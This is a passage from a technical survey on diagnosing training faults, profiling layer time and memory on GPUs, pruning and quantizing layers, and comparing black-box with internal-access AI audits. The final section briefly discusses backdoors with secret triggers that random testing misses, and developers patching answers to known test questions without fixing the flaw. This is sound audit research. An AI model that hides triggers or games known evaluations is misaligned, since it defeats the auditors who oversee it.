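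Fixed rules don't learn such shortcuts, but the ones in this test fired on nearly every run, whatever the type of fault. At least one of AutoTrainer's rules fired on 94% of the runs, and at least one of DeepDiagnosis's fired on all of them.

One measurement, the curvature of the loss, did carry over to new programs. Curvature describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. Adding it to the other measurements from the first pass through the data raised the AUROC for detecting runaway losses from 0.92 to 0.98, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Of the 219 runs whose loss exceeded one million, 211 passed that level during the first pass. Curvature was higher than normal in every layer of these runs, so there may be no single layer at fault.

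All the faults in this study were artificial, and real ones might be easier or harder to diagnose. Even so, a developer shouldn't expect the published accuracy of a learned fault finder to hold for a new program.

### Loss spikes in large models

Large language models often have a different problem, called a loss spike, in which the loss jumps after falling smoothly for thousands of steps. Some runs recover without help, and others never recover.

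Researchers disagree about whether gradients can predict training problems. *MSign* (2026) describes four models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, whose gradients grew exponentially just before training collapsed. But *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters, found that the gradient norm gave little warning of a spike. The findings may differ because *MSign* concerns runs that failed completely, while *K2-Horizon* includes brief jumps. The gradient norm is also usually a single number for the whole network, which can hide a rise in one layer.

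Researchers also disagree about which part of the network is responsible. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) compared the weight matrices of a chemistry model before and after a spike. The largest eigenvalues of the MLP matrices (a measure of how strongly they stretch certain vectors) became much more alike, while those of the attention matrices varied about as much as before. This suggests the MLPs are responsible, but the change appeared after the spike and could be a result of it. *MSign* attributes the collapses to attention instead.

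Rounding is another possible cause. The probabilities in attention always add up to 1, so the gradients for the scores used to compute them should add up to zero. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites evidence that 16-bit rounding can make this sum nonzero and destabilise training much later. It also cites an experiment in which a spike did not recur when researchers replayed the training examples from around it, starting from a different saved copy of the model. Removing those examples may therefore avoid one spike without fixing the instability in the weights that made it possible.

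## Which layers take the most time and memory?

A model that trained without faults may still be too slow or too large for the machine that has to run it. Engineers look for the cause with a profiler, which records how long each operation takes and sometimes how much data it moves. Getting a figure for each layer takes some work because a graphics processor (GPU) runs kernels rather than layers. A kernel is a small program that does one job, such as multiplying two matrices. *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (Dürrmeier and Lerner, 2026) counted 13 kernels in one layer of GPT-2 and 21 in one layer of GPT-OSS, a more recent OpenAI model.

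### Matching kernels to layers

The CPU puts each kernel in a queue and moves on without waiting for the GPU. A timer around one layer's code may therefore measure only the time spent queueing. Suppose layer 1 takes 10 microseconds (µs) to queue and 500 µs to run. If the program doesn't wait for the GPU until the end of layer 2, the timer shows 10 µs for layer 1 and adds roughly 500 µs to layer 2's time.

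Making the CPU wait after every layer attributes time to the correct layer but changes the program's behaviour. *KernelEvolve* (2025), on a Meta system for writing GPU code, warns that such waits break up work that normally overlaps and shift the timing of everything after them. According to *Argus* (2026), engineers can measure some quantities only by altering the run, and may need several runs to get them all.

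Profilers can avoid the waits by giving each kernel an ID at launch. The same ID appears in the GPU's record of when the kernel ran, so the profiler can match the kernel's running time to the operation that requested the kernel. Chu and Li (2026), in *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch*, combine these IDs with hardware counters, which record things like memory traffic. NVIDIA's counter tool reruns the whole program four to eight times to collect the 20 counters they use. Its clock differs from the timeline tool's by 10 to 100 µs per kernel, enough to assign one kernel's measurements to another. They therefore match kernels by order, for example by pairing the third run of a kernel in one record with its third run in the other. This works only if the program does the same thing every time.

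Time is harder to assign to individual operations when a compiler fuses several of them into one kernel, as it often does to avoid sending intermediate results to memory and back. If a single kernel performs a normalization and an activation function, the profiler can list both operations but measures only their combined time. Kernels from closed libraries can be even harder to match to operations. Chu and Li's tool matched 95% to 100% of kernel time to operations in two compiled test programs, but left more than 85% unassigned in a network that used NVIDIA's cuDNN library.

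Profilers can also add up their records incorrectly. *Serving Masked Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports that one PyTorch function returned exactly twice the GPU time shown in PyTorch's printed summary. Summing the raw kernel durations gave a reliable total.

### The roofline model

A long running time doesn't reveal what is holding a layer back. The roofline model gives an upper limit on its speed:

attainable speed = min(peak compute, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

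Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations per byte moved to or from memory. NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre GPU, can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, a ratio of about 295 operations per byte. A layer below that intensity is memory-bound, because it spends longer moving data than calculating, and a layer above it is compute-bound.

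Take a matrix of 4,096 by 14,336 weights, the size of each of the three matrices in an MLP of Llama-3.1-8B. It has 58.7 million weights and occupies 117 MB at 16 bits each. Producing one token takes a multiplication and an addition per weight, so the times are

```
reading the weights:  117 million bytes / 3.35 trillion per second = 35 µs
arithmetic:           117 million operations / 989 trillion per second = 0.12 µs
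```

The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, so faster ones would not help, but storing the weights in fewer bits could, as the next section explains. Smaller devices have a milder form of the same problem. *RooflineBench* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dividing line between being limited by memory and being limited by arithmetic is 9 to 38 operations per byte on five such devices, including a Raspberry Pi 5. Generating one token at a time performs only about 1 operation per byte.

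Batching changes the balance between memory reads and computation, because the GPU can read the matrix once and use it for many tokens. The times in the table also include reading each token's input and writing its output.

| Tokens processed together | Operations per byte | Moving data | Arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 35 µs | 0.12 µs |
| 80 | 78 | 36 µs | 9.5 µs |
| 40,960 | 2,956 | 486 µs | 4,864 µs |

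The second row corresponds to 80 users each waiting for their next token. The third corresponds to the model reading 80 prompts of 512 tokens, since it can process all the tokens of a prompt at once. Reading the prompts is called prefill, and generating the answer token by token is called decoding. The two times become equal at about 325 tokens. Below that, another user adds almost no time to this layer.

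### Why attention is different

Attention also uses the earlier tokens in each conversation. For each of these tokens, every layer stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Users share the model's weights, but each conversation has its own cache, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache data read per conversation. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) puts the intensity of standard attention during decoding at about 1 operation per byte, whatever the batch size.

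In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer's key-value cache stores 4,096 bytes per token. With one conversation of 8,192 tokens, reading a layer's cache takes about 10 µs on an H100, compared with 105 µs for the layer's three MLP matrices. With 50 such conversations, reading the layer's caches takes about 500 µs, while reading the MLP matrices still takes 105 µs.

Measurements show the same shift. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) profiled the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B with 16,384 tokens of context. Attention took 10.5% of decoding time with one request and 49.5% with 32.

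The caches, rather than any layer's weights, may take the most memory. Lau, Cao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *AgentPerfBench* that Llama-3.1-8B's weights fill 16 GB of an H100's 80 GB. The rest can hold the caches of about 850 conversations of 512 tokens, 56 of 8,000 or 14 of 32,000.

Dürrmeier and Lerner measured how attention's share of the time grows with context length when a single user runs a model locally. In GPT-OSS, attention took half of a layer's time at about 8,000 tokens and more than 90% at hundreds of thousands. Attention usually reached neither the memory-bandwidth limit nor the compute limit of the roofline model, because one request didn't give the GPU enough parallel work. On the newest of three GPUs, attention in Qwen3-8B used only 21% of the memory bandwidth at long contexts and less than 9% of peak compute. Splitting the cache into pieces can help, but PyTorch's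 compiler didn't choose that method automatically, so specialised software might do better.

Some newer designs also raise attention's intensity. DeepSeek-R1, for example, stores a compressed cache that all of a layer's attention heads share. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* calculates that this can bring the intensity to between 100 and 200 operations per byte, close to the point where computing speed, rather than memory bandwidth, becomes the limit on current hardware.

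### Inside one layer of Llama

Lau and colleagues broke down the time for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B during prefill on an H100, with 80 prompts of 512 tokens. They calculated each part's share of that time from the roofline rule instead of measuring it.

| Part of the layer | Share of time | Bound by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLP: first two matrices | 44.0% | compute |
| MLP: last matrix | 22.0% | compute |
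| MLP: activation function and multiplication | 7.9% | memory |
| Attention: weight matrices | 15.8% | compute |
| Attention: comparing and combining tokens | 7.2% | memory |
| Normalization and position encoding | 3.2% | memory |

The activation step does very little arithmetic but takes longer than comparing and combining tokens, because it moves so much data. Fusing it with a neighbouring matrix multiplication could save much of that time.

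Siavashi and colleagues timed decoding on Llama-3-8B, whose layers are the same size. With one request and 2,048 tokens of context, each token took 5.27 milliseconds. The first two MLP matrices took 41% of that time and the last took 22%, almost the same shares as in the prefill calculation. The shares should be similar even though prefill is compute-bound and decoding is memory-bound, because a matrix's arithmetic and its size in memory are both proportional to its number of weights.

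The same study shows why a GPU's "utilization" percentage is a poor substitute for this analysis. The H100's matrix hardware processes at least 64 rows at a time. During decoding with one request, only one row contains a real token and the rest are zeros, but the usual counter counts the zero rows as work. For one matrix, the counter showed 9.5% utilization, while the useful arithmetic was about 0.11% of the GPU's peak. Better code can't close most of that gap, because the time it takes to read the weights limits the speed.

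### Two cases on small devices

In *ProfInfer*, Zou, Roy and colleagues (2026) traced language models on small single-board computers. Their tool uses eBPF, a Linux feature, to record when each operation's function starts and returns, without changing the program. It estimates memory traffic by counting how often the processor fetches a 64-byte block from main memory.

For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, matrix multiplications took more than 97% of the time. Each token took longer to produce as the text grew, because of two multiplications inside attention. Using more than two processor cores helped only slightly, because memory couldn't supply data fast enough. Four cores were stalled for more than 80% of their cycles. In a model too large for the device's memory, the delay came from reading weights off the disk, which counting arithmetic operations would not have shown.

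The tracing slowed decoding by 1.7% to 4%, or by 0.1% when it recorded only whole tokens and groups of operations. One type of GPU ran its kernels asynchronously, so the start and return times of functions didn't show when the kernels ran, and the researchers also had to turn on a built-in profiler.

A compiler can estimate how long each layer will take before the model runs. *Analyzing Machine Learning models on a layer-by-layer basis* (Gekov, 2022) uses Arm's Vela compiler to do this for a small image classifier on the Ethos-U65, a low-power AI chip.

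| Layer | Share of arithmetic | Share of time | Use of arithmetic units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolution 1 | 9.7% | 43.9% | 10.0% |
| Convolution 2 | 51.1% | 24.3% | 94.8% |
| Convolution 3 | 34.9% | 25.6% | 61.5% |
| Convolution 4 | 4.2% | 3.5% | 54.3% |
| Fully connected | 0.05% | 2.6% | 0.9% |

Convolution 1 takes the most time, although convolution 2 has the most operations. Convolution 1 needs 2.7 million cycles for memory access and only 1.4 million for arithmetic.

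Gekov also widened convolution 3 from 90 channels to 96, and the layer's estimated time did not change. The chip processes channels in groups of eight, so 90 channels already take as long as 96. Memory access also takes longer than the arithmetic in this layer. Gekov warns that these estimates won't exactly match the real chip. One layer, which only rearranges data, is missing from the report because the compiler merged it into its neighbours.

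### When a slow layer isn't worth fixing

Amdahl's law gives the benefit of speeding up one part of a program. If the part takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In Gekov's model, the fully connected layer performs the fewest operations per second and uses less than 1% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. But it takes only 2.57% of the total time, so if it took no time, the network would be 1/(1 − 0.0257) = 1.026 times as fast. Doubling the speed of convolution 1 would make the network 1.28 times as fast.

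The slowest layer can also be a poor target for optimization. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of the same size, each taking about 3% of the time. Doubling the speed of the slowest one would save about 1.6%, while making the first two MLP matrices 10% faster in every layer would save about 4%, based on the prefill shares above.

Amdahl's law also limits the gains from new hardware. Dürrmeier and Lerner found that everything except attention ran 1.5 to 1.75 times as fast on the newest GPU as on the one before it, while attention improved much less at long contexts. If attention takes 90% of the time and doesn't improve, making everything else 1.75 times as fast saves only about 4% of the total time.

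### What an end-to-end test adds

Users care about how long they wait for an answer, and adding up the layers' times doesn't give that figure. An end-to-end test sends realistic requests to the complete system and measures the delay before the first token, the time per later token, and the number of requests completed per second. Lau and colleagues recommend increasing the number of simultaneous requests until the number completed per second stops rising.

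Queueing can matter far more than the speed of any layer. In tests of Llama-3.1-8B on one H100, the median wait for the first token was 0.34 seconds for chat and 11.7 seconds for a coding agent, which sends much longer prompts. The arithmetic for a 13,000-token prompt takes about 0.2 seconds at the GPU's peak speed, so the requests probably spent most of the 11.7 seconds in the queue. Accepting more requests at once can reduce throughput once the caches fill the memory. On two smaller GPUs, the throughput of another model running a coding agent fell from 9.2 to 2.2 requests per second when simultaneous requests rose from 200 to 320.

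The CPU can also limit speed. It prepares work while the GPU calculates, so a step takes roughly as long as the slower of the two, plus any work that can't overlap. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) notes that the CPU is often the slower one for small models, in which case speeding up a layer on the GPU may save no time. The problem is greater in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLPs for each token. In *TaxBreak* (2026), Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues found that these models launched 8 to 11 times as many kernels per token as ordinary models did. A faster CPU cut the total delay by up to 14%, even when paired with a GPU that had a lower clock speed.

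Those tests launched kernels one at a time. Software can reduce launch delays by recording a sequence of kernels and launching them together, but after every token the CPU still has to decide which requests to process next. *Blink* (2026) cites measurements in which this scheduling took up to half of the total delay. In training, *Chopper* (2025) found that launch delays mattered less as batches and sequences grew.

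Using several GPUs adds communication, and each GPU may have to wait for results from the others, so a profile of one GPU can show a long wait whose cause is on another. In mixture-of-experts models, the GPU holding the most often used experts can delay the rest. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) traces slow first tokens and timeouts to a combination of splitting text into tokens, passing data between processes, and making all the processes wait for the slowest.

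## Which layers can be removed or stored at lower precision?

Engineers can also shrink a model to reduce the computing resources it uses. Depth pruning removes whole layers from a trained model, which reduces time and memory roughly in proportion to the number of layers removed. Quantization keeps every layer but stores its numbers with fewer bits, which helps most in memory-bound layers. Either change can ruin the model's answers, so engineers usually start by ranking the layers by how much each one seems to matter to the output.

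### Layers that barely change their input

ShortGPT, a pruning method from 2024, gives each layer the score

score = 1 − average of cos(h_in, h_out)

where h_in and h_out are a token's vector before and after the layer. The average covers the tokens of some sample text, called the calibration data.

Suppose a token's vector is (3, 4) and the layer adds (1, −1), giving (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is (3·4 + 4·3)/25 = 0.96 and the score is 0.04. If another layer adds (2, −4) to the same input, the output is (5, 0), the similarity is 15/25 = 0.6 and the score is 0.4. ShortGPT would remove the first layer before the second.

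When an engineer deletes a layer, the next layer receives h_in instead of h_out. A low score means that the two vectors point in almost the same direction, so the next layer should compute almost the same result, which suggests that the deleted layer was redundant. But even a small difference between the vectors can still change a later result substantially. If a later layer subtracts the second number from the first, it gets −1 from (3, 4) and +1 from (4, 3), so deleting the layer with the score of 0.04 would reverse the sign.

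Early results suggested that models could do without many of their layers, especially deep ones. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in this early work kept more than 80% of their original accuracy on multiple-choice tests after losing 20% to 25% of their layers.

The same score can work much better on one model than on another. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied ShortGPT to five models without retraining them and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The table gives averages over three collections of text.

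| Model | Layers removed | Original perplexity | ShortGPT | Yun and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-3-7B | 7 of 32 | 14.3 | 30.0 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 32 | 8.5 | 67.2 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 of 36 | 13.7 | 262.7 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11 of 40 | 12.1 | 276.5 | 37.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 11 of 40 | 13.9 | 357.9 | 50.9 |

Yun and colleagues' own method compares every pair of layers, groups similar ones, and spreads the removals over the groups. It did better on all five models, but perplexity still rose a lot. They also warn that two layers can handle similar vectors without doing the same job.

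### Choosing an answer and writing one

Multiple-choice tests can hide the damage from pruning when they are scored by checking which option the model gives the highest probability, without making it write an answer. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same exam questions both ways. Only the earliest layers mattered much when they compared probabilities, but removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops when the models had to write their answers.

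The effect of removing a layer also depends on the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing an early layer lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on a test of choosing a sensible continuation, while removing a middle or late layer made almost no difference. On a test of looking up the value stored under a given key, the loss reached 80 points for the first few layers and was close to zero for later ones. The pattern differed on school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, which require a written solution. In Qwen3-8B, removing layers such as 6, 23 and 35 (the last) caused large drops, of more than 50 points in the worst cases.

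Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers. This doesn't fit well with their results for Llama-3.1-8B, where the largest losses on the same maths problems came from early and middle layers. A safer conclusion is that layers that look dispensable on one test can be essential on another.

Written answers are more fragile partly because mistakes accumulate. If a damaged model has a 0.5% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, it has about a 37% chance of finishing a 200-token solution without one. To test whether this explained the whole loss, Shrestha and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only whether the correct digit was the most probable next token. Removing 7 of the model's 28 layers reduced its accuracy from 96% to 37%, and retraining raised it only to 74%, so pruning had damaged the arithmetic itself. In one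 example, a pruned model set up a problem about chickens and eggs correctly but then calculated 32 × 6 as 364.

Removing even one layer can damage a particular skill. Without layer 23, Qwen2.5-7B made many more bracket-matching errors when writing code. Removing a layer harmed news summarisation much less than maths or coding.

### How much retraining recovers

Shrestha and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers written by the original models. With general training data, one version of Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required writing.

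They then made recovery easier by retraining all the remaining weights on GSM8K's own training problems. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.3% to 0.9% on the test problems after losing 8 of its 32 layers, and retraining brought it back to 51.5% at best. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 89.4% to 2.1% after losing 7 layers and recovered to 65.2%. Mistral-7B started at 46.1% and reached only 11.3% after retraining with 8 layers removed, although errors in its training answers may have held it back.

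With about ten times as much general training data, Qwen2.5-7B kept 54% of its original score on GSM8K, a maths test, instead of 33%. Its average over four writing tasks rose only from 47% to 48%, because it got worse at summarising and at one of the two coding tests.

A much larger retraining effort also left a gap. Minitron, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with half its layers removed, received about 94 billion tokens of further training. After Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it further, it solved 23.9% of the GSM8K problems. Its developers reported better results after several more stages of training that the public version had not gone through. A company with enough data and computing power may therefore be able to recover the lost performance, and Shrestha and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

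### How calibration changes the choice of layers

An analyst can also score a layer by removing it and measuring the effect on the output, which requires calibration data and a measure of damage. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared two such combinations on three models. One used perplexity on ordinary web text, and the other used how strongly the model favoured the correct answers to commonsense questions. For each combination, they tried seven ways of searching for the best set of layers to remove.

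The table shows results for the simplest search, which scores each layer once and removes the seven with the lowest scores. Accuracy is the average over six multiple-choice tests, and none of the models was retrained.

| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy, web text → questions | Perplexity, web text → questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 74.6% | 55.5% → 58.0% | 19 → 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9% | 59.3% → 62.5% | 21 → 166 |
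| Qwen3-8B | 74.1% | 58.9% → 55.4% | 25 → 7,165 |

Calibrating on web text mostly removed neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the models, while calibrating on questions spread the removals more widely. The choice of calibration data changed perplexity enormously but accuracy much less. For Qwen3-8B, calibrating on questions gave lower accuracy on questions than calibrating on web text did.

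Kim and colleagues claim in their subtitle that calibration matters more than search. This is true of perplexity and mostly true of which layers the search removes, but not of accuracy. Across all the experiments, changing the calibration moved average accuracy by at most 5.8 points, while changing the search method moved it by up to 7.5. They acknowledge this. They changed the data and the measure of damage together, so their results can't show how much the data alone matters.

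More elaborate searches brought modest gains at best. On Llama-3-8B, calibrated on questions, the simplest search took 9 minutes and gave 58.0% accuracy. The most accurate took 71 minutes and gave 60.9%, and the slowest took almost four hours and gave 60.1%. The searches sometimes selected different layers to remove. For Qwen3-8B calibrated on web text, no layer appeared in all seven selections.

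Choosing layers by the effect of removing them seems to work better than choosing them by similarity. On the WikiText-2 collection, which both teams used, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 14.7 after the simplest search removed seven layers, compared with 63.4 after ShortGPT removed seven. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 17.5 and 231. This comparison gives the search an advantage, because it chose layers by their effect on perplexity, the same measure used in the test.

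### Lowering one layer's precision

Quantization rounds each number to one of a limited set of values. In a common b-bit scheme, these values are whole multiples of a step s, from −(2^(b−1) − 1)s to (2^(b−1) − 1)s. The step is just large enough for this range to cover the largest absolute value in a group of numbers.

At 4 bits, the multiples of the step run from −7 to 7. For the weights 0.7, 0.2 and −0.1, the step is 0.1 and rounding changes nothing. At 3 bits, the multiples run from −3 to 3, so the step grows to 0.233 and the weights become 0.7, 0.233 and 0. A single outlier can cause similar damage at 4 bits. If the group also contains a weight of 7, the step is 1 and the other three weights become 1, 0 and 0.

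Some layers tolerate this rounding much better than others. Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MXSens*, measure each layer's sensitivity as follows, treating each weight matrix as a separate layer:

1. Run the original model on calibration text and save its final output Y.
2. Lower the precision of layer i only, run the model again, and save the new output Y_i.
3. Compute the error e_i = ‖Y − Y_i‖².
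4. Return layer i to full precision and repeat with the next layer.

They combine these scores with a similar score for each column of a matrix, and give the sensitive parts 6 or 8 bits instead of 4. In one test, LLaMA-3-8B had a perplexity of 7.63 at an average of about 4 bits, compared with 8.11 for the better of two rival methods and 6.13 for the original model. But both rivals had lower perplexity on Qwen1.5-7B.

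Changing the calibration text made little difference. On one model, average accuracy was 58.0% with WikiText-2 and 58.3% with web text. The effect was much smaller than calibration's effect on pruning, perhaps because the method of measuring damage stayed the same.

### Restoring one layer's precision

The test can also run in reverse. The analyst lowers the precision of the whole model, restores one layer, and measures how much the loss falls:

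r_i = loss(all layers low) − loss(all layers low except i)

The two tests can rank layers differently because rounding errors interact. Suppose a model has three layers, A, B and C, and lowering their precision raises the loss by these amounts:

| Layers at low precision | Rise in loss |
| --- | --- |
| A | 3 |
| B | 2 |
| C | 2 |
| A and B | 5 |
| A and C | 5 |
| B and C | 9 |
| A, B and C | 10 |

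The first test ranks A as the most sensitive because lowering A's precision alone increases the loss the most. In the reverse test, A ranks last because restoring it reduces the loss only from 10 to 9, while restoring either B or C reduces it from 10 to 5. Most of the loss from B and C occurs only when both are at low precision, so restoring either one removes it. The first test suits a model that stays almost entirely at high precision, and the reverse test suits one that is almost entirely at low precision.

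The same problem affects pruning, because one layer may act as a backup for another, like the components in the first section's patching experiments.

Measuring every piece of a large model separately takes too long, so Li, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleBITS*, estimate the effects from gradients. The estimate for piece i is

s_i = |g_i · Δw_i|

where Δw_i is the change in its weights and g_i is the gradient of the loss for those weights. They checked the estimates for whole layers against the actual effect of restoring each one. Gradients from the quantized model put the layers in the right order, although they exaggerated the effects. Gradients from the full-precision model did not give a useful ranking. This makes sense because training ends where the gradients are close to zero, so they carry little information about larger changes. The failure doesn't show that actually lowering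 one layer at a time would also give a bad ranking.

*dMX* (Franco, Colbert and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing the precision of each layer in Llama 3.2 1B. The first ranked the layers by lowering the precision of each one separately and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. The second learned the precision of all the layers together, choosing 4 or 8 bits for each. The two did about equally well when nearly every layer had to use 4 bits. At averages of roughly 5 to 7 bits, the separate ranking gave higher perplexity and usually lower accuracy, probably because it missed interactions between layers.

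### Where the sensitive layers are

Studies from 2026 disagree about which part of a network is most sensitive to lower precision:

| Study | Model | Most sensitive part | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harma and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 | early layers | final output error with one matrix lowered |
| Harma and colleagues | Qwen1.5-7B | middle layers | same |
| HosseinpourFardi and colleagues | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | last layers | curvature of an error inside each block |
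| Li and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | second and last layers | gradient estimate with the whole model at 3 bits |

The difference between LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B appears to be a real difference between models, because Harma and colleagues used the same test on both.

The two Mistral results probably differ because they use different measures, although the model versions also differ slightly. In *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role*, HosseinpourFardi, Alihadi and colleagues (2026) calculated how sharply the error in a block's own attention output grows as its weights change. This score rose 381-fold from the first block to the last. Unlike a test at the final output, it doesn't include what later blocks do to the error. An error in an early block has many more layers in which to grow. In the much smaller GPT-2, the researchers multiplied each block's score by the number of blocks the error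 would pass through, which reduced perplexity from 75.0 to 67.3 at an average of 3.5 bits.

The two results for Llama-3-8B are harder to reconcile. One study lowered a single matrix to 4 bits and left the rest of the model intact, while the other estimated the effect of whole layers in a model already damaged by 3-bit rounding. The studies differ in the number of bits, the size of the part tested and the state of the other layers, so it is unclear which of these explains the disagreement.

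The kind of matrix may also matter more than a layer's depth. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues tested Mistral-7B with a simple rule that needs no sensitivity score. It gives the first two MLP matrices in every block one bit more than the attention matrices, and the last MLP matrix one bit less. With at least 3 bits for every matrix and an average of 4.5, the rule gave a perplexity of 6.93, compared with 7.16 for the curvature score and 6.64 for the original model. At an average of 3.5 bits, the curvature score did better, with a perplexity of 7.51 compared with 7.88 for the rule.

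This rule may not suit other models. Franco and colleagues found nearly the opposite in three small models, where the last MLP matrix was among those that most often needed high precision. Outliers in the activations may explain some of the difference, because their study lowered the precision of activations as well as weights, while the Mistral experiment lowered only weights.

A single score for a layer can also hide large differences within it. Li and colleagues found that the most sensitive weights lie in a few rows and columns of each matrix, so they set the precision separately for each block of 64 by 128 weights. For Llama-3-8B at about 3.1 bits on average, this gave a perplexity of 6.6, compared with 10.9 when the same rounding method used equal precision everywhere. The original model's perplexity was 5.5.

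### From a score to a changed model

Layer scores are a good reason to try one change before another, but they can't show that a combination of changes is safe, because most methods score layers separately and then add up the scores. In HosseinpourFardi and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2's attention weights, an allocation averaging 3 bits gave some layers more than 3, so at least one other layer had to drop to 2. Perplexity was 86.4, compared with 38.4 when every layer had 3 bits. The total score didn't reflect how suddenly the model breaks down at 2 bits.

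Checking the changed layer by itself isn't enough either. In another experiment, the same team adjusted the first block of a quantized Mistral-7B, where most of the weights were stored at 2 bits, to bring its attention output closer to the original model's. The block's error became 4.6 times smaller, and the improvement held on data not used for the adjustment. But the other 31 blocks depended on this block's output, and the whole model's perplexity rose from 7.4 to 239.5.

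An engineer should therefore test the complete model on the work it will do, including written answers if users will ask for them. It also makes sense to start with a small change. In Shrestha and colleagues' tests, removing two layers and retraining kept about 85% to 90% of the original performance and made the model 10% to 15% faster. Removing a quarter of the layers made it only about 30% faster, with much larger losses in maths and coding.

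## Does looking inside find more than black-box testing?

Engineers can check whether a pruned model still works by reading its answers, without access to its layers, and many security tests work the same way. An auditor who also has the weights can run all of those tests and every method in the earlier sections, but has limited time. When researchers gave the same auditor different tools and counted the flaws it found, tools that read or changed activations often added little, and one made the results much worse.

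### The argument for internal access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that an auditor needs more than inputs and outputs. At the time, outside auditors of the leading AI systems mostly had nothing else, as far as the public knew. The paper distinguishes five kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows, for example |
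| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | outputs for chosen inputs | test sets, hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | some internal information, such as output probabilities | attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | the ability to run any procedure on the model, but not to copy it | gradient attacks, reading activations, fine-tuning |
| White-box | the weights themselves | all of the above, plus copying the model |
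| Outside-the-box | code, training data, documents, internal test results | tracing a flaw to the data or to a design decision |

The biggest problem for black-box testing is the number of possible inputs. If a flaw appears on a share p of them, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A hundred random tests have a 0.2% chance of missing a flaw that affects 6% of inputs, but even a million have a 99.9% chance of missing a backdoor that appears on one input in a billion. Testers don't usually pick inputs at random, but they have little to guide them when looking for a secret trigger.

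Casper and colleagues give other reasons too. A black-box tester can't separate a model from the filters around it, so a refusal may come from a filter when the model itself would have answered. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors who can fine-tune the model can also look for dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally show. Companies may object that an auditor could leak the weights, so de facto white-box access is an attractive compromise.

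Black-box tests have their own advantages. They measure the behaviour users will see, whereas a probe can detect information the model never uses. They work on any model, including a commercial service that returns only text, and anyone can check a result by sending the same input again.

### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage, an early attempt to use a network's internals in testing, borrows an idea from software engineering. Programmers measure how much of a program's code their tests run, because a test can't reveal a mistake in a line it doesn't run. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates.

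The trained network in the first section shows what can go wrong. With its weights rounded to multiples of five, it becomes

```
h1 = ReLU(5 − 5z)
h2 = ReLU(5x + 5y − 5)
output = σ(5 − 5·h1 + 5·h2)
```

The input x = 1, y = 1, z = 0 activates both hidden units, so this single test reaches 100% neuron coverage, and the network gets it right. The network is wrong only for x = 1, y = 0, z = 1, which activates neither unit, so a tester guided by neuron coverage has no reason to try it.

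Later criteria are harder to satisfy. Some divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many the tests reach. Others count the neurons that have ranked among the most active in their layer. A criterion called NLC scores a whole layer at once, based on how much its neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tested seven coverage criteria, though not NLC, against a measure that ignores the network under test. They used four image datasets and five networks. Their alternative, geometric diversity, is

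G = det(V · Vᵀ)

where each row of V describes one test image. For two images with descriptions (1, 0) and (0, 1), G is 1. If the second is (0.8, 0.6), which is closer to the first, G falls to 0.36, and for two identical images it is 0. The descriptions are activations from VGG-16, so the method does look inside a network, but always the same public one.

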